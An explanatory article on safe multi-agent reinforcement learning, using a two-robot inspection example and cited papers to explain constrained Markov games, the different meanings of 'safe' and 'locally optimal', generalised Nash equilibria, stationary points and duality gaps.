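# Safe but not globally optimal: what constrained multi-agent policies can guarantee

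## What does it mean for a group of agents to act safely?

Safe multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error to earn a high reward while keeping some measure of harm within set limits. An agent here is anything that observes its situation and chooses actions, such as a warehouse robot, a car, a building's energy controller or a computer program. Much of the vocabulary comes from earlier work on single agents. A group adds a difficulty because whether one agent's action is safe can depend on what the others do at the same moment.

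Designers of multi-agent systems rarely find the best safe way for the agents to act together. They usually settle for a safe way that no single agent can improve alone, and they use a mathematical model of the environment to judge both its safety and whether an agent could improve it. How useful such a result is depends first on the meaning of "safe", which has several exact definitions, some far weaker than others.

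### Two cars at a junction

Gu, Kuba and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation*, give the example of two cars that both decide to cross an unprotected junction, neither aware of the other. Suppose each car gains by crossing and a collision is the only harm. Crossing at once is then safe and optimal for a car alone on the road, but two cars that both follow this rule collide every time they meet. Checking each car's rule by itself would not reveal this danger.

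Both cars could always wait, which is safe, but then neither would get across. If each driver instead tosses a coin and crosses on heads, one car crosses alone half the time, but the two collide a quarter of the time. A traffic light does better because it shows green to one road and red to the other, so the cars never collide. Each car still crosses with probability one half, as it did with the coins, and the only difference is how the two cars' choices are correlated.

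Agents can also depend on one another when there is no risk of them colliding. *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (2026) gives the example of buildings that control their own energy use but share the grid's capacity. *SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) describes three robots that carry one large payload past an obstacle. One robot has to push sideways while the other two keep moving towards the goal, and if the payload hits the obstacle, the crash is hard to attribute to any one of them. Blaming all three equally makes their corrections conflict, and the team gets stuck. Among policy documents, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists "multi-agent stability" as one of ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents, and counts multi-agent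 practice among the areas still under research.

### The constrained Markov game

The usual model for such problems is the *constrained Markov game*. *Provably Efficient Generalized Lagrangian Policy Optimization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, Wei and colleagues, 2023) credits it to work that Altman and Shwartz published in 2000. At each step the world is in some *state*, a description full enough that what happens next depends only on it and the agents' current actions. For the two cars, the state could record each car's position and speed. Every agent picks an action, and *transition probabilities* give the chance of each possible next state.

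A *policy* is an agent's rule for choosing: for every state, it assigns a probability to each available action. A *joint policy* is the rule by which all the agents together choose, and it may link their choices. In a *product policy* each agent draws its action independently of the others, given the state, so the probability of a joint action is a product:

π(a | s) = π₁(a₁ | s) × π₂(a₂ | s) × … × πₙ(aₙ | s)

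The coin-tossing cars follow a product policy. Cars at a traffic light follow one only if the model includes the light's colour in the state. Otherwise the light is a shared random signal, and the resulting joint policy is not a product policy. Terminology varies, and Gu and colleagues write "joint policy" where they mean a product policy. Zheng and colleagues restrict the agents further by having each one act on its own observation instead of the full state.

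After each joint action, the agents receive a *reward*, a number that measures progress on the task. A reward t steps ahead has weight γᵗ, where the *discount factor* γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 1/2, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2. Cooperating agents look for a joint policy with a high expected total, which is the average over the randomness in the policies and the environment. The same model also covers competition. Ding and colleagues study two players, where one tries to increase a shared reward and the other to decrease it, while one limit applies to their combined use of a resource.

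The constraints come from a second set of numbers. A *cost* c measures harm, or the use of something scarce, at each step, and a *limit* d caps its expected total:

E[ Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d

A joint policy that satisfies every such constraint in the model is *feasible*, regardless of its reward. The cars that always wait follow a feasible policy. Sometimes no feasible policy exists, so authors usually assume that one does. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025) make this assumption in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, and Ding and colleagues formally assume that some joint policy stays under the limit by some margin.

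Models differ in whether each agent has its own safety costs or the whole team shares one. Gu and colleagues give each agent its own cost functions, which depend only on the state and that agent's action. A collision between two cars that both set off must therefore be modelled as a state they reach one step later. This approach also captures delayed harm. In another of their examples, a car runs a red light when no pedestrian is in danger, but the resulting traffic soon creates hazards for other drivers. Zheng and colleagues use one cost and one budget for the whole team, which suits tasks such as carrying a payload together.

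Limits can also require an agent to act at random. Suppose a courier robot has a fast route with a cost of 2 and a slow route with a cost of 0, and its average cost must not exceed 1. Always taking the fast route would break the limit, and always taking the slow one would waste time, so the best policy takes the fast route with probability one half. Kushwaha and colleagues, citing Altman (1999), report that a single agent with finitely many states and actions has a best policy that does not change over time, though it may have to randomise.

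The *environment model* consists of the transition probabilities, the costs, and any assumptions the designer makes about the other agents. Every claim that a policy is feasible is relative to such a model.

### Safe on average or safe at every step

The limit above is an *average-cost constraint*. It restricts the mean over all runs of the system, and single runs may exceed it. A limit of 1 permits a policy under which ninety-nine runs in a hundred cost nothing and the remaining run costs 100. Li, Kim and Herbert (2026), in *Safe Score Matching*, note that even the best policy under an average limit can break the underlying safety condition in particular runs. They work instead with an *every-step constraint*. If h(s) measures how badly state s violates the condition, with positive values for a violation, the requirement is

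h(sₜ) ≤ 0 for every step t

Kushwaha and colleagues list ordinary cases that require this version of safety. Exceeding a robot arm's maximum torque even once can ruin the hardware. Cars must keep a minimum distance apart, and drones must stay inside an altitude corridor. For groups, *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (2026) requires every agent's constraints to hold at every step. It defines them on what that agent can observe locally, because no agent sees the whole state.

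Several other requirements lie between these two. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven common formulations, and a policy can be safe under one but unsafe under another. Suppose two policies control the same robots, and each step in an unsafe state adds an undiscounted cost of 1. Under the first policy, one run in a hundred has 100 unsafe steps and the rest have none. Under the second, every run has exactly one.

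| Requirement | One run in 100 has 100 unsafe steps | Every run has one unsafe step |
|---|---|---|
| The expected number of unsafe steps is at most 1 | satisfied | satisfied |
| At most 5% of runs contain an unsafe step | satisfied | violated |
| No run contains more than one unsafe step | violated | satisfied |
| No step is ever unsafe | violated | violated |

A policy that fails in 1% of runs can have the same expected cost as one that fails in every run, so a limit on expected cost cannot separate them. For this reason, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), who train humanoid robots and drones, treat a limit on the probability of a collision as a different problem in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*. The probability that a run contains any unsafe step is never larger than the expected number of unsafe steps. Wachi and colleagues use this inequality to replace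 the limit on probability with an easier limit on the expected number. Holding the expected number to 0.05 keeps failures to at most 5% of runs, but it also rules out the first policy in the table, which fails in only 1%.

Discounting can weaken an average limit further. With γ = 0.99, a collision at step 100 counts for about 0.37 of a collision at the start, and one at step 500 for less than 0.01. This weighting makes far less sense for crashes than for money, so Zheng and colleagues don't discount violations. They score each run by its worst violation, at full weight whenever it occurs, and then average over runs.

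Limits on average cost remain popular partly because expected cost has the same mathematical form as expected reward, so an algorithm can subtract a weighted cost from the reward and optimise the result. An average is also the right measure for some harms. Battery use and wear, for example, add up over time, and a frugal day makes up for a wasteful one, though nothing makes up for a collision.

### Two robots and two sites

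*On the Duality Gap of Constrained Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Huang and Zhou, 2024) gives an example small enough to work out by hand, in which two abstract agents each choose between actions 0 and 1. The robots below are invented for illustration, but the numbers come from the paper.

Two robots inspect two sites, A and B. At every step each robot goes to one of the sites, and an inspection counts only if both robots are at the same site (one might carry the lamp and the other the camera). They choose independently, with no shared random signal. The model has a single state, so the robots face the same choice at every step. The first robot always chooses A with probability p, and the second always chooses A with probability q.

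Both robots are at A with probability pq and both at B with probability (1−p)(1−q). Otherwise they have split up and the step is lost. An inspection at either site earns a reward of 1. The discount factor is 1/2, so the weights of all the steps add up to 2, and the expected total reward is

2pq + 2(1−p)(1−q)

Safety here means that the robots neglect neither site. Chen and colleagues express it as a score that has to stay above a floor:

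2pq ≥ 1/8 and 2(1−p)(1−q) ≥ 1/8

A floor under a score is equivalent to a limit on a cost. If each step without an inspection at A costs 1, the expected total cost is 2 − 2pq, and the floor of 1/8 becomes a limit of 15/8.

Each policy is a point (p, q) in a square with p along the bottom and q up the side. All four corners are infeasible. At (1, 1) both robots always go to A, so B gets no inspection; at (0, 0) A gets none; at the other two corners the robots never meet. The rest of the edges are infeasible too, so both robots have to randomise. The feasible policies form a lens-shaped region between the curves q = 1/(16p) and q = 1 − 1/(16(1−p)). Its tips are at about (0.07, 0.93) and (0.93, 0.07), and along the diagonal p = q it runs from (1/4, 1/4) to (3/4, 3/4).

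At the centre of the lens, where p = q = 1/2, each site's score is 1/2, four times its floor, and the reward is 1. At the tips, the robots nearly always go to different sites. Each site's score there equals its floor of 1/8 and the reward is only 1/4, but these policies are also feasible.

Neither robot can tell from its own number whether the pair is safe. If the second robot has q = 0.8, the policy is feasible when the first has p = 0.2 but infeasible when p = 0.8, because B then gets too few inspections. Feasibility also depends on whether the robots act independently. If both floors rose above 1/2, the lens would vanish and no product policy would be feasible, but robots that followed a common coin toss could satisfy floors as high as 1.

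These constraints apply to averages, and a single run can fall well short of them. Even at the centre, the robots have a (3/4)⁴ chance, or about 32%, of not meeting at A in any of the first four steps. The later steps are discounted so heavily that the score for A in such a run is below 1/8.

### What a guarantee has to state

The claim that a group of agents "is safe" is incomplete unless it specifies the property that holds, the model for which someone has proved it, and the policies it covers. For example, the main theorem of Gu and colleagues applies to a constrained Markov game with fixed transition probabilities and costs. It guarantees that every agent's expected discounted cost stays within its limits and that the expected reward never falls from one round of learning to the next. It covers the sequence of product policies that one particular algorithm produces when all the agents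 follow it exactly. That algorithm must compare old and new policies in every state, which Gu and colleagues concede can be intractable in practice, so the programs that people actually run only approximate it.

Other papers have similar gaps. Mestres and colleagues prove bounds on how far their method can violate a constraint during training, but acknowledge that their experiments with a humanoid robot and a drone do not meet some of the assumptions. Li and colleagues start from a constraint that must hold at every step, but they learn from data which states are safe, so they check the trained policy by experiment. Such experiments can provide good evidence, but they support a different claim from the one in the theorem.

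For the two robots, the guarantee is that in the one-state model with discount factor 1/2, every product policy whose p and q lie in the lens has an expected score of at least 1/8 at each site. The guarantee does not apply if a software update moves p out of the lens, or if a locked door keeps one of the robots away from A.

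## How do a safe policy, a locally best one and the best one differ?

Every point in the two robots' lens is safe in the model, but the expected reward ranges from 1/4 at the tips to 5/4 at the best points. A designer who asks only for a safe policy may get a very poor one. Stronger targets also require that no agent can improve the policy alone, that no small joint change improves it, or that no other safe policy has a higher expected reward. The highest possible reward depends on whether the agents may share a random signal.

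Chen and colleagues work out two values for this example: 5/4 for the best product policy, and 2 for a relaxed version of the problem, which equals the best reward with a shared signal. The other figures for the robots follow from the reward formula and the two floors by short calculations. These become easier if p and q are measured from the centre of the lens. With p = 1/2 + x and q = 1/2 + y, the expected reward 2pq + 2(1−p)(1−q) becomes

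1 + 4xy

The robots earn more than 1 when they lean towards the same site and less than 1 when they lean towards different sites. If either robot splits its time evenly, the reward is 1, whatever the other does.

### Policies that no agent can improve alone

A *generalised Nash equilibrium* is a feasible joint policy that no agent can improve by changing its own policy alone while the constraints still hold. Let F be the set of feasible joint policies, J the shared reward, and π₋ᵢ the policies of all the agents except agent i. Li and Azizan (2024), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium*, define a policy π* in F as an equilibrium if, for every agent i,

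J(πᵢ, π*₋ᵢ) ≤ J(π*) for every πᵢ such that (πᵢ, π*₋ᵢ) is in F

Without constraints, F contains every joint policy, and this is the ordinary Nash equilibrium. The condition on πᵢ generalises it by making the changes allowed to agent i depend on the other agents' policies.

Li and Azizan also call this target "person-by-person optimality", as opposed to the "team optimality" of the best joint policy. *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (Alatur, He and colleagues, 2023) calls it a "Nash policy", and *Independent Learning in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (Jordan, Barakat and He, 2024) calls it a "constrained Nash equilibrium". Both of these papers let the agents have different rewards, provided that whenever any one agent changes its policy, a single *potential function* changes by the same amount as that agent's own reward. In a team with one shared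 reward, that reward is the potential function.

Algorithms rarely reach an equilibrium exactly, so Alatur et al. and Jordan et al. use an approximate version in which no agent can gain more than a small amount ε. Suppose both robots choose site A with probability 0.3. The first could lower its probability to about 0.208 before A's score reached its floor, which would raise the reward by 0.073. The second could do the same if the first stayed at 0.3, so (0.3, 0.3) is an approximate equilibrium with ε = 0.073.

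### All the equilibria of the two robots

To find the exact equilibria, hold q still and vary p. Raising p by a small amount δ changes the reward by (4q − 2)δ, so the first robot's best choice depends on where the second usually goes:

- If q is below 1/2, the first robot gains by going to B more often, until A's score reaches its floor at pq = 1/16.
- If q is above 1/2, it gains by going to A more often, until B's score reaches its floor at (1−p)(1−q) = 1/16.
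- If q is exactly 1/2, no change in p affects the reward.

The same reasoning applies to the second robot with p and q exchanged. A pair is an equilibrium when each robot's choice is the best one given the other's, so the only equilibria are the following points.

| Equilibria | Where they lie | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| An arc along A's floor | pq = 1/16, with p and q between 1/8 and 1/2 | 1 to 5/4 |
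| An arc along B's floor | (1−p)(1−q) = 1/16, with p and q between 1/2 and 7/8 | 1 to 5/4 |
| The centre of the lens | (1/2, 1/2) | 1 |
| The two tips | about (0.933, 0.067) and (0.067, 0.933) | 1/4 |

Along A's floor, the reward simplifies to 9/4 − 2(p + q). At the ends of the arc, such as (1/8, 1/2), the sum p + q is 5/8 and the reward is 1. In the middle, at (1/4, 1/4), the sum is 1/2 and the reward is 5/4.

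The tips are equilibria because neither robot has another safe choice while the other stays put. At the tip (0.933, 0.067), both safety scores are at their floors. If the second robot stays at q = 0.067, a smaller p pushes the score at site A below its floor, and a larger p does the same at site B. The second robot is equally stuck if the first stays put. Moving together to (0.9, 0.1) would raise the reward from 0.25 to 0.36 and the safety score at each site from 0.125 to 0.18, but neither robot can safely make its half of the move first.

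An equilibrium can therefore have the lowest reward of any feasible policy. In this example the reward is the sum of the two site scores, so the floors alone guarantee a reward of at least 1/4, and the tips get exactly 1/4.

### Where the concept comes from

The idea predates machine learning. In *A social equilibrium existence theorem* (1952), the economist Gerard Debreu considered social systems in which each agent's permitted actions depend on what all the others do. In equilibrium, every agent takes a permitted action and has no reason to switch to another permitted one. Debreu gave general conditions under which such an equilibrium exists.

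In *Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy* (1954), Debreu and Arrow used an "abstract economy", their generalisation of a game, to prove that a model of production, exchange and consumption has an equilibrium. A market fits this generalisation because prices, which depend on everyone's trades, determine what each household can afford.

Rosen (1965), in *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games*, studied games in which a player's payoff and constraints may both depend on every player's strategy. He proved that an equilibrium exists and that a stricter condition on the payoffs makes it unique. *The generalized Nash game proposed by Rosen* considers the case where one constraint applies to all the players together, as the robots' floors do. It reduces that game to a classical one and derives Rosen's existence result from Arrow and Debreu's. In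 2000, Altman and Shwartz applied the model to constrained Markov games and gave sufficient conditions for an equilibrium whose policies do not change over time. By the time Facchinei and Kanzow (2007) surveyed the subject, the model had spread from economics to many other fields.

This history explains why the target looks more natural in economics than in robotics. Rival firms choose separately, so they could plausibly settle where none gains by changing its choice alone. But a designer who programs two robots can change both policies at once. Accepting a pair of policies that neither robot can improve alone is then a compromise, because the designer gives up any improvement that requires changing both together.

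### Improvements that need more than one agent

A *joint local optimum* is a feasible joint policy that agents cannot improve through small changes without breaking a constraint, even if several of them change together. An equilibrium can fail to be a joint local optimum in two ways, and the robots illustrate both.

At the centre of the lens, the reward surface is a saddle. Since the reward is 1 + 4xy, a change by one robot alone doesn't affect it. If both robots go to A with probability 0.6, the reward rises to 1.04, but if one goes with probability 0.6 and the other with 0.4, it falls to 0.96. The safety constraints don't cause this, because both scores are well above their floors. Teams without constraints can get stuck in the same way.

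On the arcs the shared constraint is responsible. At (1/6, 3/8), A's score is exactly at its floor and the reward is 7/6, or about 1.17. Either robot would earn more by going to A less often, but that move alone would break the floor. The robots differ in how much reward they can gain per unit of A's score that they give up:

- If the first robot lowers p by a small δ, the reward rises by (2 − 4q)δ = 0.5δ and A's score falls by 2qδ = 0.75δ. The ratio is 0.67.
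- If the second robot lowers q by δ, the reward rises by (2 − 4p)δ = 1.33δ and A's score falls by 2pδ = 0.33δ. The ratio is 4.

This ratio is the robot's Lagrange multiplier for the constraint. When the two robots' multipliers differ, the team can gain from a trade. The first robot goes to A slightly more often, which loses 0.67 of reward per unit of score, and the second uses the extra score to go to B more often, which gains 4 per unit. For example, moving to (1/5, 5/16) leaves A's score exactly at its floor and raises the reward to 1.225. Along this arc, the multipliers are 1/q − 2 for the first robot and 1/p − 2 for the second. They are equal only at (1/4, 1/4), where both are 2 and no further trade raises the reward.

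### Stationary points and normalised equilibria

A joint policy at which one set of prices works for all the agents is a *stationary point*, or *KKT point*, after the mathematicians Karush, Kuhn and Tucker. Write R for the robots' reward, S_A and S_B for the two site scores, and λ_A and λ_B for the prices. A feasible point inside the square is a KKT point if prices exist that meet three conditions:

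- Neither price is negative.
- A price is zero unless the corresponding score is at its floor.
- The sum R + λ_A S_A + λ_B S_B has zero slope in both p and q.

The robots' problem has exactly three KKT points. The multiplier on A's floor is 2 at (1/4, 1/4), and the multiplier on B's floor is 2 at (3/4, 3/4). The third point is the centre, a saddle where both multipliers are zero. It qualifies because the KKT conditions depend only on slopes, and a saddle is flat to first order, just as a peak is. The tips are not KKT points because the slopes there cancel only if both multipliers equal −1. The conditions rule out negative multipliers, which mean that the team would gain by moving away from the limits.

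A KKT point is usually also an equilibrium. Jordan and colleagues prove an approximate version of this for potential games in which all the agents share one cost function. Multipliers that satisfy the KKT conditions for the whole team also satisfy them for each agent when the others' policies stay fixed. Each agent then faces a single-agent problem, in which a nearly stationary policy is nearly optimal, so the agent can gain very little by changing only its own policy. The proof needs technical conditions, including that a safe policy with some margin is within reach at each update. An equilibrium need not be a KKT point, as the one at (1/6, 3/8) shows.

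Rosen's theory offers a way to choose among the equilibria that a shared constraint creates. In a *normalised equilibrium*, each player has a positive weight, and the player's Lagrange multiplier for the shared constraint is a common multiplier divided by that weight. With equal weights, all players have the same multiplier, and for a team with one reward this is the KKT condition again. The point (1/6, 3/8) is also a normalised equilibrium, but for weights in the ratio 6 to 1, because the multipliers there are in the ratio 1 to 6. The tips are not normalised equilibria for any positive weights.

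A game can have more than one normalised equilibrium with equal weights. The encyclopedia entry *Concave game* gives a sufficient condition for the normalised equilibrium to be unique for given weights. For a team with one reward and equal weights, the condition requires the reward to curve downwards in every joint direction. The robots' reward doesn't meet it, because the reward curves upwards when both lean towards the same site. They have three normalised equilibria with equal weights, and the centre is the worst of them.

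### The best product policy

The *global optimum* is the feasible joint policy with the highest reward. Suppose first that the agents must choose independently. To earn more than 1, both robots must lean towards the same site. If that site is B, p and q are both below 1/2, and lowering either one raises the reward until A's score reaches its floor. At the floor, pq = 1/16 and the reward is 9/4 − 2(p + q), which is highest when p + q is lowest. Two positive numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal, so p = q = 1/4 and the reward is 5/4. By symmetry, (3/4, 3/4) is equally good. Chen and colleagues give these two policies as the optimal product policies.

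Alatur and colleagues prove that the feasible product policy with the highest potential is always a generalised Nash equilibrium. For a team, this holds because if one agent could safely improve the best policy alone, the result would be a better feasible policy, which is impossible. However, an algorithm that finds an equilibrium may not have found the best policy.

For the robots, the joint local optima happen to be global optima too. Alatur and colleagues provide an example where they differ. Two agents choose once between actions 1 and 2. They earn 3 if both choose 1, 4 if both choose 2, and 2 if they choose differently. Both choosing 2 also costs 1, and the expected cost must not exceed 1/2. If x and y are now the probabilities that the agents choose action 2, the constraint is xy ≤ 1/2 and the expected reward is

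3 − x − y + 3xy

The agents earn 3 if they always choose action 1. Alatur and colleagues note that this is a Nash policy and that the best product policy earns about 3.09, with x = y ≈ 0.707. The formula shows that always choosing action 1, which is safe, is also a joint local optimum. If the agents raise x and y together from zero, the reward falls to 2.67 when both equal one third and returns to 3 only when both equal two thirds. They reach the cost limit at 0.707. No sequence of small improvements leads from 3 to 3.09, even if both agents change their policies together. The loss here is only about 3%, but the definition of a joint local optimum does not limit how large it can be.

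### The best policy with a shared random signal

If both robots watch the same fair coin and go to A on heads and B on tails at every step, they always meet. The expected total reward is then 2, the most the model allows, and the score at each site is 1. Any probability of heads from 1/16 to 15/16 also satisfies both floors and earns 2. Independent robots have to randomise separately to satisfy the floors, so they sometimes miss each other. At (1/4, 1/4), they meet with probability only 5/8. The resulting loss of 3/4 in expected total reward is also this problem's *duality gap*, the difference between the value of a constrained problem and the value of its relaxation with penalty weights.

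The signal helps only because of the constraints. Without the floors, both robots could go to A every time and earn 2. Chen and colleagues point out that a cooperative problem without safety constraints always has a best policy in which no agent randomises, which makes it a product policy. In Alatur and colleagues' example, agents that use one fair coin to switch together between action 1 and action 2 earn 3.5 at an expected cost of exactly 1/2, while independent agents earn about 3.09.

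A joint policy that uses a signal can also be an equilibrium. *Constrained Phi-Equilibria* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2024) considers a mediator who draws a joint action at random and tells each player only its own recommended action. The joint policy is an equilibrium if it satisfies everyone's constraints and no player can gain through a *safe deviation*, a rule for departing from the recommendations that still satisfies that player's constraints. The robots' coin policy qualifies, and so does the tip of the lens, because a mediator can draw the two recommendations independently. The signal raises the best reward from 5/4 to 2, but the worst equilibrium still earns 1/4.

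In a game without constraints, players who toss a coin to choose between two equilibria with a mediator are still in equilibrium. Constraints can break this property, as Bernasconi and colleagues show with an example. In one equilibrium, the second player's expected cost is exactly at its limit, so it cannot play its profitable action more often without exceeding the limit. In the other, the first player's behaviour keeps costs far below the limit but leaves the second player nothing to gain. When the players mix the two equally, the slack from the second equilibrium offsets the extra cost in the first. The second player can then play its profitable action all the time and raise its payoff from 1/6 to 1/2. This is allowed because the constraint limits only the average cost over the whole mixture.

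### Three meanings of "locally optimal"

Authors use "locally optimal" for three different properties. Li and Azizan use it for a policy that no agent can improve by changing only its own part. In their theory, each agent always takes the same action in a given state, chosen from a finite set, so two different policies can't be arbitrarily close. A test based on arbitrarily small changes would therefore rule out no policy, but a test based on changes by one agent still can.

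Other work uses "locally best" to mean a stationary point. Chen and colleagues describe the results of Lu and colleagues (2021) and Ying and colleagues (2023) for safe multi-agent learning as convergence to stationary points. *Convergence of Regret Matching in Potential Games and Constrained Optimization* (2025) explains that at an approximate stationary point, taking a small step uphill and then returning to the nearest permitted point leads almost exactly back to the start. In that paper's setting, each agent has its own set of permitted strategies and there is no shared constraint. The conditions for a stationary point therefore separate agent by agent, so in potential games of this kind, stationary points and Nash equilibria coincide. A shared safety constraint links the agents' conditions through its Lagrange multiplier, so the two can differ.

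In general optimisation, a local optimum is a point that no small permitted change can improve. For a team, this is the joint local optimum, the strictest of the three properties in the robots' example.

| Robots' policy (p, q) | Reward | No robot can improve it alone | Stationary point | No small joint change improves it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.3) | 1.16 | no | no | no |
| (0.933, 0.067) | 0.25 | yes | no | no |
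| (1/6, 3/8) | 1.17 | yes | no | no |
| (1/2, 1/2) | 1 | yes | yes | no |
| (1/4, 1/4) | 1.25 | yes | yes | yes |

A policy that passes more of these tests does not necessarily have a higher reward. The centre passes two and has a reward of 1, while (0.3, 0.3) passes none and has a reward of 1.16. All three properties describe which changes would not improve a policy, but none limits how far its reward can be from the best.

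## Why do designers settle for a local optimum?

A policy that no agent can improve alone may achieve only a small fraction of the reward the team could get, so designers have little reason to aim for one if they can find the best safe policy. They often can for a single agent, or for a team that shares full information and has no safety limits. Finding the best policy becomes hard when several agents choose independently under limits that depend on their combined actions, and it gets harder as the team grows and as each agent sees less of the situation.

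### Two easy problems

Take a single agent under average-cost constraints. A designer can search over *visit frequencies* instead of policies. For each state s and action a, the frequency is

ν(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

The frequency ν(s, a) is the discounted share of time that the agent spends taking action a in state s, scaled by 1 − γ so that the shares add up to 1. The expected total reward is the sum of r(s, a) ν(s, a) over all states and actions, divided by 1 − γ. Every expected cost has the same form. The frequencies must also fit the environment, so the share of time in each state must equal the share that starts there plus the share that flows in from other states. All these expressions are weighted sums of the frequencies.

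Maximising a weighted sum under such conditions is a *linear programme*, which algorithms can solve in time polynomial in its size. The policy's probability of taking action a in state s is then ν(s, a) divided by the total of ν over all actions in s. For the courier robot, the only unknown is the share of trips on the fast route, which the cost limit fixes at one half.

This method relies on a known model. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) considers a single agent whose transition probabilities are known only to lie within a range, and whose constraint must hold in the worst case. The worst case for the reward may not be the worst case for the cost, so a single set of frequencies no longer describes the problem. In the paper's example, the problem has a duality gap even with one agent, and the gap disappears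 when the range shrinks to a single value.

The second easy problem involves a team with a shared reward, full information and no safety limits. In each state, some joint action has the highest long-run value, and the agents can always take it. They don't need to randomise, so they lose no reward by choosing independently. *Value iteration* finds such a policy by repeatedly working out the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it.

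### Independent choices under shared limits

Suppose one controller moved both robots. Its linear programme would have four frequencies, one for each pair of sites (AA, AB, BA and BB). The reward is 2(ν_AA + ν_BB), and the floors require ν_AA and ν_BB to be at least 1/16 each. The controller would always keep the robots together and earn 2.

Robots that choose independently face one more condition. The probability that both are at A has to equal the product of their separate probabilities of being there:

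ν_AA = (ν_AA + ν_AB)(ν_AA + ν_BA)

Because the four frequencies add up to 1, this is the same as ν_AA ν_BB = ν_AB ν_BA. The controller's solution violates this equation because the left side is positive and the right side is zero. Chen and colleagues prove that, in general, a constrained team problem with independent choices is the controller's linear programme plus quadratic equations of this kind for every state and joint action.

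The extra equations destroy a property that makes linear programmes easy. A set is *convex* if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. Linear conditions always produce convex sets, but the quadratic ones don't. The two best product policies, (1/4, 1/4) and (3/4, 3/4), show this:

| Policy | AA | AB | BA | BB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1/4, 1/4) | 1/16 | 3/16 | 3/16 | 9/16 |
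| (3/4, 3/4) | 9/16 | 3/16 | 3/16 | 1/16 |
| Halfway between them | 5/16 | 3/16 | 3/16 | 5/16 |

In the last row, ν_AA ν_BB is 25/256 but ν_AB ν_BA is 9/256, so two independent robots cannot produce these frequencies. The halfway point would still earn 5/4 and raise the score at each site to 5/8, five times the floor.

An algorithm that improves its policy step by step can stop at one that is not the best, whichever coordinates are used. In terms of frequencies, the reward is linear but the set of safe policies is not convex. In terms of p and q, the lens of safe policies is convex, but the reward on it is a saddle and drops to 1 at the centre, halfway between the two best policies.

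Chen and colleagues note that nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for the general combined problem, optimisation with both linear and quadratic equations. They also cite work from 1987 suggesting that such problems are probably NP-complete, which would make a fast general method very unlikely. They do not prove that constrained-team problems include the hardest in this broad class, and some problems in the class, such as the robots' problem, are easy.

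### The duality gap

A common way to handle limits is to turn them into prices. The designer pays the robots λ_A for each unit by which A's score exceeds its floor, charges them at the same rate for a shortfall, and does the same for B with a price λ_B. Neither price may be negative. The robots then maximise

L = R + λ_A (S_A − 1/8) + λ_B (S_B − 1/8)

with no separate constraints. For a single agent with a known model, the right prices make the highest value of L equal to the best safe reward. For the two robots, no prices do. Putting in the formulas for the reward and the scores gives

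L = 2(1 + λ_A)pq + 2(1 + λ_B)(1−p)(1−q) − (λ_A + λ_B)/8

If one robot's probability stays fixed, L is a straight line in the other's, so L reaches its highest value at a corner of the square. At (1, 1) only the first product survives, at (0, 0) only the second, and at the other two corners neither does. The highest value is therefore

2 + 2 max(λ_A, λ_B) − (λ_A + λ_B)/8

A safe policy never has a shortfall, so its L is at least as high as its reward. This expression is therefore an upper bound on the best safe reward for any choice of Lagrange multipliers. The bound is tightest, at 2, when both multipliers are zero, because for each unit of the larger multiplier the second term adds 2 and the third subtracts at most 1/4. The best product policy earns 5/4, so the duality gap is 2 − 5/4 = 3/4.

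The figure of 2 is also the best reward the robots can get with a shared signal. Once the Lagrange multipliers are fixed, the robots face a team problem without constraints. That problem has an optimal solution in which no robot randomises, so a shared signal wouldn't raise its value. With a shared signal, the original constrained problem is a linear programme, which has no duality gap, so its best reward is also 2. Chen and colleagues conclude that a gap exists exactly when every optimal joint policy needs correlated choices.

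Alatur and colleagues also found a gap in their example. The upper bound is lowest at a price of 1, where it is 3.5, about 0.41 above the value of the best product policy. At that price, always taking action 1, which is safe, and always taking action 2, which has twice the permitted cost, tie for the highest value of L. An algorithm that solves the priced problem could return either policy.

*A Strong Duality Result for Constrained POMDPs with Multiple Cooperative Agents* (Khan and Subramanian, 2023) contradicts these examples. It states that the gap is zero for teams whose agents randomise independently, even when each sees only part of the situation. But the one-shot example of Alatur and colleagues fits the theorem's model if every reward and cost after the first step is zero. A short calculation confirms that the example has a gap, so the theorem cannot hold as stated. The error seems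 to be that the proof treats the penalised objective as convex in the agents' mixtures. It would be convex if mixing two joint policies with independent randomisation produced another such policy, but usually the mixture makes the agents' choices correlated.

### Why prices send the robots back and forth

The *primal-dual* or penalty method looks for good prices by trial and error. It finds the best policy at the current prices, raises the price on any floor that the policy misses, lowers the price on any floor that it exceeds, and repeats. Chen and colleagues ran it on the two-robot problem with a step size of 0.1 and both prices starting at zero:

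1. At zero prices, meeting at A every time is as good as any other policy, so the method picks (1, 1). B's score is 0, which is 1/8 too low, so B's price rises to 0.0125.
2. B now pays slightly more than A, so both robots switch to B for good, which is (0, 0). A's price rises to 0.0125 and B's falls back to zero.
3. A pays slightly more, and the robots return to (1, 1).

The method alternates between these two policies forever, and both are unsafe. Smaller steps would not help, because at every pair of multipliers the best policies are corners of the square. With a multiplier of 2 on A's floor, (1/4, 1/4) is a stationary point of L but not a maximum, because L is 1.25 there and 5.75 if the robots always meet at A.

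A random draw between the two corners would fix this, because each corner supplies the inspections that the other lacks. The robots have to share the draw, since separate draws would put them back at the centre of the lens. They also have to repeat it at every step, because a single draw at the start of each run would meet the floors on average over many runs, but in any one run a site would get no inspections.

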